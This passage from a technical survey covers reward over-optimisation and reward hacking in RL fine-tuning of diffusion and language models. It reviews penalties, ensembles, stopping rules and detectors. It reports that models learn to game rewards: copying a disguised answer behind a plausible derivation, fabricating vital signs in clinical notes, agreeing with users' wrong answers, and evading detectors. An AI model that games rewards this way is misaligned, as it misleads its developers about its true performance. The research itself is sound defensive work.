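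Samplers for flow models normally add no noise after the start. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step and adjusts the velocity to keep the distribution of pictures at every t unchanged. With its noise schedule and steps of equal length, the KL penalty on a given velocity difference is proportional to (1 − t)/t. The penalty is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so it protects fine detail, which the model settles late, much more than layout. Other methods drop this weighting. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, penalises the squared velocity difference, which is then only roughly a KL divergence.

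The path divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between final images, so limiting it limits both. However, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that it also penalises changes in the sampling process that leave the distribution of final images the same. For example, if one step shifts every picture by three standard deviations of the step's noise and the next step shifts it back, the path divergence is 9 nats and the final divergence is zero.

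The fixed starting noise causes a related problem. Suppose the reference model draws a cat or a dog equally often for a prompt, and the starting noise almost completely decides which. A policy that always draws dogs is only 0.69 nats from the reference model, counting only the animal drawn. But if the reference model turns a "cat" noise into a dog only once in a million attempts, the path divergence is at least 6.9 nats, which is half of ln(10⁶). A value of β suitable for final images could therefore be far too strict for paths.

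### Policy gradients and reward gradients

DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO train by policy gradient. They treat each denoising step as an action and make the random choices along a path more likely if the final picture scores well. This works with any score, including the output of an object detector. The updates are noisy, though, because every step gets credit for the final score whether or not it helped. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) estimates that close to half of the individual updates may lower the reward, and attributes the random changes of style observed in Flow-GRPO's pictures to this noise.

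If the reward is a neural network, developers can instead use backpropagation to calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, and update the generator accordingly. ReFL does this at a randomly chosen denoising step, and DRaFT at the last few. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods and the policy-gradient ones can be written with a common loss, and differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of improvement. Reward gradients have little random error, but those based on a predicted final picture can be badly biased at early steps, because the reward model is then scoring a blurry average of many possible pictures. Policy gradients are unbiased but become noisier as the picture nears completion.

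Reward gradients might also encourage hacking, since they show which small pixel changes would wrongly raise the reward model's score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) traces this hypothesis to earlier work and mentions that DRaFT's developers saw images lose variety and develop visual patterns specific to each reward.

McAllister and colleagues partly tested whether access to the reward gradient is harmful in itself. Their method generates two pictures from the same starting noise and moves the model towards the better one. It scored 84.3 on a separate test of how well pictures match their prompts. Using the reward model's true gradient gave almost the same score, 83.7, but backpropagating that gradient through the sampling steps gave only 68.8. So access to the gradient did little harm by itself. The test measures only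 prompt matching, so the low score for full backpropagation may reflect unstable training instead of hacking.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give another reason to suspect methods that train only the last steps. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, they argue that the picture has nearly settled by then, so further training overfits details and makes hacking worse. Their method stops training at the step where the score levels off. But policy gradients also produce plenty of hacking, and settling the question would require human judges to compare the methods at equal reward.

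### What over-optimised pictures look like

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B separately on several rewards for about 3,000 steps. The model generates each image as a sequence of tokens, so the study shows what the rewards encourage but not how diffusion models respond to them.

With HPS, a learned model of human preference, colours became vivid and then unrealistically saturated, while the pictures matched their prompts less well. Most quality measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. With an object detector as the reward, the model produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. All the rewards led to distorted shapes, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly.

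These distortions appear because the reward models barely penalise them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, with visible distortions in only one picture of each pair. HPS scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time, a widely used aesthetic score 42%, and ImageReward, another preference model, 68%, counting ties as half. The team then used about 200 labelled pictures to write a prompt asking a vision-language model whether a picture contained distortions. This check picked the clean picture 80% of the time. Adding it to the HPS reward raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

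Diffusion models show similar signs. McAllister and colleagues found that their model's images looked best after about 200 rounds of training and then became steadily more saturated. At round 830, Flow-GRPO produced images with strong horizontal stripes for almost all prompts, but the stripes were gone five rounds later. A developer who inspects only one checkpoint could easily miss such a fault.

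Rewards for legible text cause a different failure. They typically compare the text in the picture with the requested words and subtract points for wrong letters. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds from a model trained this way, and Zhu and colleagues show another such model that produced plain text on flat backgrounds. These failures occurred even though the reward can't exceed 1, so a ceiling isn't enough when the reward ignores most of what makes a picture good.

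### Training with and without the penalty

Flow-GRPO offers the clearest comparison. One task rewards images with the right objects, counts, colours and positions (the GenEval benchmark), and the other rewards legible text. Zhu and colleagues collected the figures in the table. The last three columns are learned quality scores on prompts outside the training tasks.

| Model | Task score | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
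|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, objects / text | 0.63 / 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Objects: Flow-GRPO, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Objects: Flow-GRPO, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Objects: centred reward distillation | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| Text: Flow-GRPO, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text: Flow-GRPO, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| Text: DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
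| Text: centred reward distillation | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

With the penalty, Flow-GRPO kept nearly all of the task score and most of the original quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, since the penalised run eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalised run with better pictures. Gao and colleagues found that the two were equivalent for language models. A likely reason for the difference is that counting objects correctly doesn't require changing a picture's general look. The penalty can preserve that look while the model learns to count, whereas stopping early would leave the model unable to count.

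The penalty slows training. In He and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 steps of GRPO brought the object score to 0.94 without a penalty but only to 0.81 at β = 0.01. They also trained models to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. Accuracy was 1% for the original model, 28% after training without a penalty, 27% at β = 0.01 and 9% at β = 0.04, so a strong penalty can also suppress new abilities.

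Image quality can stay high while variety falls, and quality scores don't measure this loss because each is computed from a single image. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a preference model, as the reward without a KL penalty, image quality did not drop but the images for each prompt became very similar.

McAllister and colleagues switched the penalty off in their main experiments because it can hide differences between algorithms. Every reward they tried reduced variety, PickScore fastest and a vision-language model's judgement of prompt matching slowest. Their method raised the reward much faster than Flow-GRPO did, but at equal reward the two had lost about the same amount of variety. In further runs with the penalty set to β = 0.04, the images kept more variety but scored lower on prompt matching and preference.

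### Penalties that depend on the picture

He et al. argue that only pictures with misleadingly high scores need a penalty. Their method, GARDO, calculates each picture's uncertainty as the share of its batch that it outscores on the training reward, minus the average share it outscores on two other reward models. If the training reward is for legible text, a picture that outscores 95% of its batch on that reward but an average of 25% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty.

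GARDO also periodically resets the reference model to the current policy and gives a larger positive advantage to good pictures that differ from the others in their group. The table shows results after 2,000 steps on the object task. HPSv3 is a preference model that GARDO doesn't use. Variety is the average distance between image features, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Object score | HPSv3 | Variety |
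|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as fast as unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 score still fell below the original model's. The paper also reports good scores on ImageReward and aesthetics, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses those two models to choose which pictures to penalise. A hack that raises both of those scores along with the training reward would escape the penalty. The resets also let the policy drift further from the original model.

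The β = 0.01 run in the table also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. He and colleagues found that this change alone slightly reduces hacking, because the division does the most harm when rewards are almost equal, as they often are for pictures generated from the same prompt.

**Centred reward distillation**, from Zhu and colleagues, makes the penalty depend on the reward. Like DPO, it starts from the exponential tilt, which contains an unknown constant, β log Z. It removes the constant by subtracting the average over a group of images for the same prompt, then trains the policy so that its centred log ratios match the centred rewards. It estimates each log ratio by adding noise to the image and comparing how well the policy and a reference model predict the velocity.

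This gives training a finite target, as IPO does for preference pairs. But the reference model in the log ratios slowly follows the policy, so the target keeps moving. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for moving away from the original model and multiply it by the picture's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A picture that scores 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty, so the policy can change low-scoring pictures more freely than high-scoring ones. The plain text on flat backgrounds came from a run in which the reference model followed the policy too quickly.

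In the earlier table, centred reward distillation preserved quality about as well as Flow-GRPO with KL, slightly better on the object task and slightly worse on text. Its main advantage over Flow-GRPO is speed. DiffusionNFT is also fast, but it had much lower quality and a higher text score, so the quality comparison isn't at equal reward.

### Regularising the distribution of outputs

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty and add a bonus that depends on the final images. In the main version, the bonus for an image is its average distance from the policy's other images minus its average distance from the original model's images for the same prompt.

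Suppose a prompt allows only two pictures, A and B, a distance of 1 apart. The original model draws each half the time, but the policy now draws A 90% of the time. The bonus is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for A and 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for B. Training therefore pushes the policy back towards an equal mix, where both bonuses are zero.

The experiments added three kinds of bonus to RAM, a fast existing method with a velocity penalty. For a fair comparison, Passaro and colleagues tested each run at the first checkpoint that reached a given reward. The table shows the results at an object score of 0.96, averaged over three seeds. Drift measures how far the image features of the policy's pictures are from those of the original model's pictures, and variety is the average perceptual distance between two pictures for the same prompt.

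| Method | Drift | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| With the main bonus | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| With a bonus for matching average features | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| With a bonus for variety only | 114.5 | 0.225 |

Changing β alone didn't achieve this. RAM reached 0.96 on all three seeds only at β = 2, not at smaller or larger values. The bonuses add 3% to 9% to the time per step. Even the most varied version lost a quarter of the original variety, compared with 42% for RAM. The main bonus is the cleanest evidence because it uses no separate image encoder, while the other two train on features that may resemble those used in the measurements.

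The main bonus does little to stop a new hack from appearing. If a hacked picture lies at a distance D from all normal pictures, its bonus is about D − D = 0 while such pictures are rare. Once half the policy's pictures are copies of it, the bonus has fallen to −D/2. This regularisation is therefore better at preventing a collapse into one kind of picture than at penalising rare bad ones. It also preserves any biases in the original model, as Passaro and colleagues acknowledge.

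### Preference pairs for diffusion models

Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO by replacing log-probabilities with prediction errors. For a noisy copy of each picture, let e be half the policy's squared error minus half the reference model's. The margin is β(e_rejected − e_preferred), and the rest of the loss is the same as in DPO.

A squared error has no upper limit, so the policy can always widen the margin by getting worse at the rejected picture. If e rises by 1 for the preferred picture and by 3 for the rejected one, the margin grows by 2β and the loss falls, although the model is worse at both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where picture quality could deteriorate as the margin grew. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes the same exploit in a newer model, whose developers added "anchor" losses to stabilise training.

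Fu and colleagues reduce the weight of the rejected picture whenever its part of the update would increase the error on the preferred picture. If g and h are the gradients of the errors on the preferred and rejected pictures, the preferred picture's error doesn't rise as long as that weight is at most |g|²/(g·h). With g = (1, 0) and h = (2, 1), the limit is 0.5, so an update at full weight would raise the preferred picture's error.

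This guarantee holds only for very small steps. To save compute, the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its parameters, with a safety margin to allow for the difference. The method protects the preferred pictures in the training data, but the loss still has no minimum, and the error on rejected pictures can keep growing.

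## Detecting over-optimisation and correcting the reward during training

Penalties and bounded rewards make over-optimisation less likely, but they don't guarantee that quality keeps rising with the proxy reward. Developers therefore have to measure quality during training. The measurements help them decide when to stop, and can expose errors in the reward early enough to correct them.

### What to log

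The most useful plot shows the average proxy reward and an independent judge's score on held-out prompts, both against √KL. Over-optimisation begins where the judge's score starts to fall.

The judge used to detect over-optimisation has to make different mistakes from the reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) scored their trained policies with both a large reward model, trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models used in training, and a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those data. The PaLM 2 judge revealed more reward hacking.

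It also helps to know the most reward a policy could gain at a given KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the optimal policy's gain in reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between it and the reference model in both directions. Developers can estimate this limit from the reference model's samples before training. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A run far below the limit is diverging from the reference model in ways that don't raise the reward. Like the earlier estimate of Z, this estimate becomes unreliable when a few samples dominate.

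A rare hack can have little effect on the average reward and the KL divergence. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a hack that scores 50 points above the rest and is e^20 times as likely as under the reference model. It raises the average reward by only 0.05 and the KL divergence by about 0.02 nats. The largest reward and the largest density ratio would both reveal it, but 61% of batches of 500 contain no such output. Developers should therefore track these maxima over many batches.

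*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares whole distributions of proxy and gold scores for the same reason. In the paper's runs, the two distributions moved closer at first, then apart again at high KL divergence.

Simple statistics about the text can also help detect over-optimisation. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Such a change doesn't prove that the policy is hacking the reward, but it helps developers choose which outputs to read. They should also sample several answers per prompt and check how much these differ, since the average reward doesn't measure variety.

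### When to stop

The numbers in this table are invented. The judge compares each checkpoint with the starting model on 400 held-out prompts.

| Step | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Highest proxy reward | Judge's win rate | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 50% | 180 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 58% | 190 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 64% | 210 |
| 600 | 36 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 66% | 240 |
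| 800 | 64 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 65% | 310 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 58% | 420 |

The win rate peaks at step 600, but each win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is too large to distinguish steps 400, 600 and 800. A sensible rule is to take the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best. Here that is step 400, which has less than half the KL divergence of step 600. The highest reward jumps at step 800, which is a good reason to read the outputs from that step even though the win rate has barely moved.

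It would take about 4,500 prompts per checkpoint to show, at two standard errors, that step 600 is two points better. Comparing the two checkpoints' answers directly takes less work. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, step 600 should win 52.2% of these comparisons, and about 2,000 of them would be enough to detect that advantage.

Noise also makes the highest-scoring checkpoint look better than it is. Among 20 equally good checkpoints, the highest measured win rate is on average 1.9 standard errors too high, or about 4.5 points here. A final test on fresh prompts removes this bias. A single low reading may also be noise, so waiting for two or three in a row before returning to a saved checkpoint is safer. Adding prompts doesn't correct any errors the judge shares with the reward model.

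Some researchers have automated the decision to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that stops runs based on their downstream evaluation scores. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking the reward, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. It has not yet been tested on real training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports using a reward-hacking detector to stop the training of a Llama 2 model. GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained with a KL penalty.

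### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores, which are the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Here are three invented answers, with a multiple of one half:

| Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
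|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hack that fools one model: 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Hack that fools all five: 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Averaging favours the hack that only one model overrates, while the two cautious rules reject it. Similarly, Coste and colleagues found that with best-of-n on noisy labels, averaging led to over-optimisation but the cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed the small KL penalty described earlier to prevent it.

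No rule helps against a hack that every member scores too highly. If the members' errors have variance s² and pairwise correlation c, the average of k members has an error variance of s²(c + (1 − c)/k). With c = 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the policy approaches one trained on the true reward, but shared errors remain.

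Coste's reward models shared the same pretrained model and preference data, and differed only in their random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters by pretraining five T5 language models and fine-tuning each one five times on preference data. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models from the same pretraining run gave each other's top-ranked answers scores that were too high.

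Ensembles were more reliable when their members had different pretraining than when they shared it. In best-of-n selection of summaries with the largest models, the win rate was 90% for an ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for one with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for a single model.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Policies trained with these ensembles still produced the lists and the doubled length, and one trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but that far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that an unusual output is good.

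Combining scores also requires the models to have a common zero. Bradley-Terry models don't have one, so the lowest of five scores may just reflect where one model's zero lies. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory and compute, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes one shared network with several small output layers, and takes the lowest score. However, Eisenstein's results suggest that ensemble members sharing nearly all their parameters probably share more of their errors.

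### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

Another remedy is to collect preferences on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, the policy's gold scores fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies kept positive scores even at high divergence. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, probably in part because the pooled set was four times as large by the end. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

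The original model was the most reliable starting point for each round. Policies that continued from the previous round kept its over-optimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair an over-optimised policy, which is another reason to keep early checkpoints.

### Choosing which outputs to label

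Expert labels are expensive, so the choice of outputs to label matters. Labels on the reference model's typical outputs can easily miss the reward errors that training will exploit. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the outputs that the judge overrated made up 0.1% of the total before training and 96% after training at β = 0.1.

Their method, *envelope sampling*, chooses outputs that an optimised policy might plausibly favour. Let h be the true reward, q the distribution that supplies outputs for labelling, and r the judge's score after correction. The *regret* is how far a policy trained on r falls short of one trained on h, measured by the true reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that

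regret ≤ C/(2β) × Var_q(h − r).

The variance measures the remaining error on the labelled distribution. C is the largest density ratio between q and any policy obtained by moving gradually from r to h.

1. Mix the two rewards as (1 − t)r + th, and let π_t be the exponential tilt for the mixture. The regret equals 1/β times the integral from t = 0 to 1 of (1 − t) times the variance of h − r under π_t.
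2. No output is more than C times as likely under π_t as under q, so each of those variances is at most C × Var_q(h − r).
3. The integral of (1 − t) is 1/2, which gives the bound.

In the example, the uncorrected judge's error barely varies on typical outputs, but C is almost 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

Nobody knows h in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both h and r lie within a certain range of the judge's score. For each output, they find the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward in this range would give it. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives the envelope. By a theorem of Shtarkov, no other choice of q has a smaller worst-case C.

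Let s be an output's probability under the judge-optimised policy, meaning the exponential tilt for the uncorrected judge. The output's weight in the envelope, before rescaling, is

s/(s + (1 − s)e^(−D/β)), with D = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S).

M limits the standard deviation of the judge's error under that policy, and S limits the difference between the judge's largest and smallest errors. With D = 3 and β = 0.25, an output with 1% probability gets a weight of 0.999, almost the same as one with 99% probability. The envelope therefore raises the share of outputs that are still rare under the judge-optimised policy.

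There are two ways to sample from the envelope. Rejection sampling draws outputs from the judge-optimised policy and keeps each one with a probability proportional to its weight divided by s. This can be very slow. In small simulations at β = 0.5, keeping one output would have taken between 240,000 and 13 million draws. The other way is to add a bonus of β log(weight/s) to the judge's score and train a policy on the sum, for which the optimal policy is the envelope. This worked in settings small enough to list every output, but nobody has shown that it scales to full language models.

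The same example also shows how many labels the method can save. Suppose its bad outputs take K forms, which share a small probability ε. A label corrects the judge only on the output labelled. Finding every bad output takes on the order of K log K labels on outputs drawn from the envelope, and no other distribution can do fundamentally better. Labelling typical outputs instead takes about 1/ε times as many. With 100 bad outputs sharing a probability of 1%, the theorem implies that about 1,500 envelope labels find them all with 95% probability. After 7,000 labels on typical outputs, there is a 95% probability that at least 12 remain unfound.

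### Envelope sampling in practice

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a larger Qwen3 model judged their completeness. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, even invented ones. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings.

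GPT-5.6, standing in for the experts, labelled eight notes and then rewrote the judge's scoring instructions to fix the errors it had found. The table shows results after 128 DPO updates against the corrected judge, averaged over three seeds. Severe fabrication means at least three invented vital signs.

| Model | Severe fabrication | Quality (0–1) | Original judge's score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
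| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.830 |
| Labels on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| Labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 | 0.852 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage, but quality hardly rose above its starting level.

In the second experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the right answer or the user's, which made it possible to calculate the exponential tilt exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% after optimisation against the judge at β = 0.25. Using 256 labels on typical answers reduced the error rate after optimisation to 33.5%, while using 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

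Labelling plain samples from the judge-optimised policy, much like one round of Wolf's procedure, is simpler and does nearly as well in some cases, so a team could reasonably try it first. It reduced the trivia error rate to 4.8%. In the clinical task after 64 updates, it left 1 severe fabrication in 192 notes, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for labels on typical notes. The envelope did clearly better in simulations where the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts, because the judge-optimised policy produced mostly the most overrated one and its samples rarely exposed the others.

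The theory assumes that training reaches the exponential tilt, but many real runs stop well before it. It also assumes that the judge's errors lie within a known range, which developers usually can't verify. The clinical result still needs a test with physicians, because a language model supplied both the labels and the final quality scores.

### Signals from gradients and weight updates

Reading outputs may not reveal a hack if the reasoning looks genuine. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The policy could copy the answer and write a plausible derivation around it.

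One detection method calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make each output more likely. It compresses these gradients and sorts them into two clusters, and an expert then inspects 16 examples from each. In the experiments, a language model filled the expert's role. On logic problems, the method achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed hacks and false alarms) of about 80%, compared with 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. Its accuracy fell once more than 90% of outputs were hacks, so it works best as an early warning.

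Penalising whatever a detector flags can teach the policy to evade the detector. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead leaves the reward unchanged and lets flagged outputs update only a set of added weights. These weights are meant to absorb the unwanted behaviour so that developers can remove it.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, measure whether the weights keep changing in the same direction during training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the starting weights from the current ones and find the direction that accounts for most of the change. They then compare this direction at steps 20 and 80, where a similarity of 1 means it has not moved. The similarity averaged around 0.8 in a clean run. In a run where the model learned to hack the reward,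 the average was about 0.2 lower, and some layers had a similarity below 0.1.

This is not yet an early warning. With ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the comparison at step 80 probably came after the model had learned the hack. Learning a legitimate new skill might also change the direction.

Deng and colleagues also used the finding to prevent hacking. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions of change, and then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

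| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction did more than slow training down, since the peaks were at least as high as without it. But the table covers two passes, which the reported batch size implies take about 190 steps, and the runs with 5 and 10 directions began hacking at about step 200. The table therefore seems to end just before hacking began in those runs. The run with one direction showed no hacking in all 400 steps. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary. It covers one 3-billion-parameter model and one planted loophole, and the method needs clean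 examples, which are hard to obtain when the loophole is unknown.
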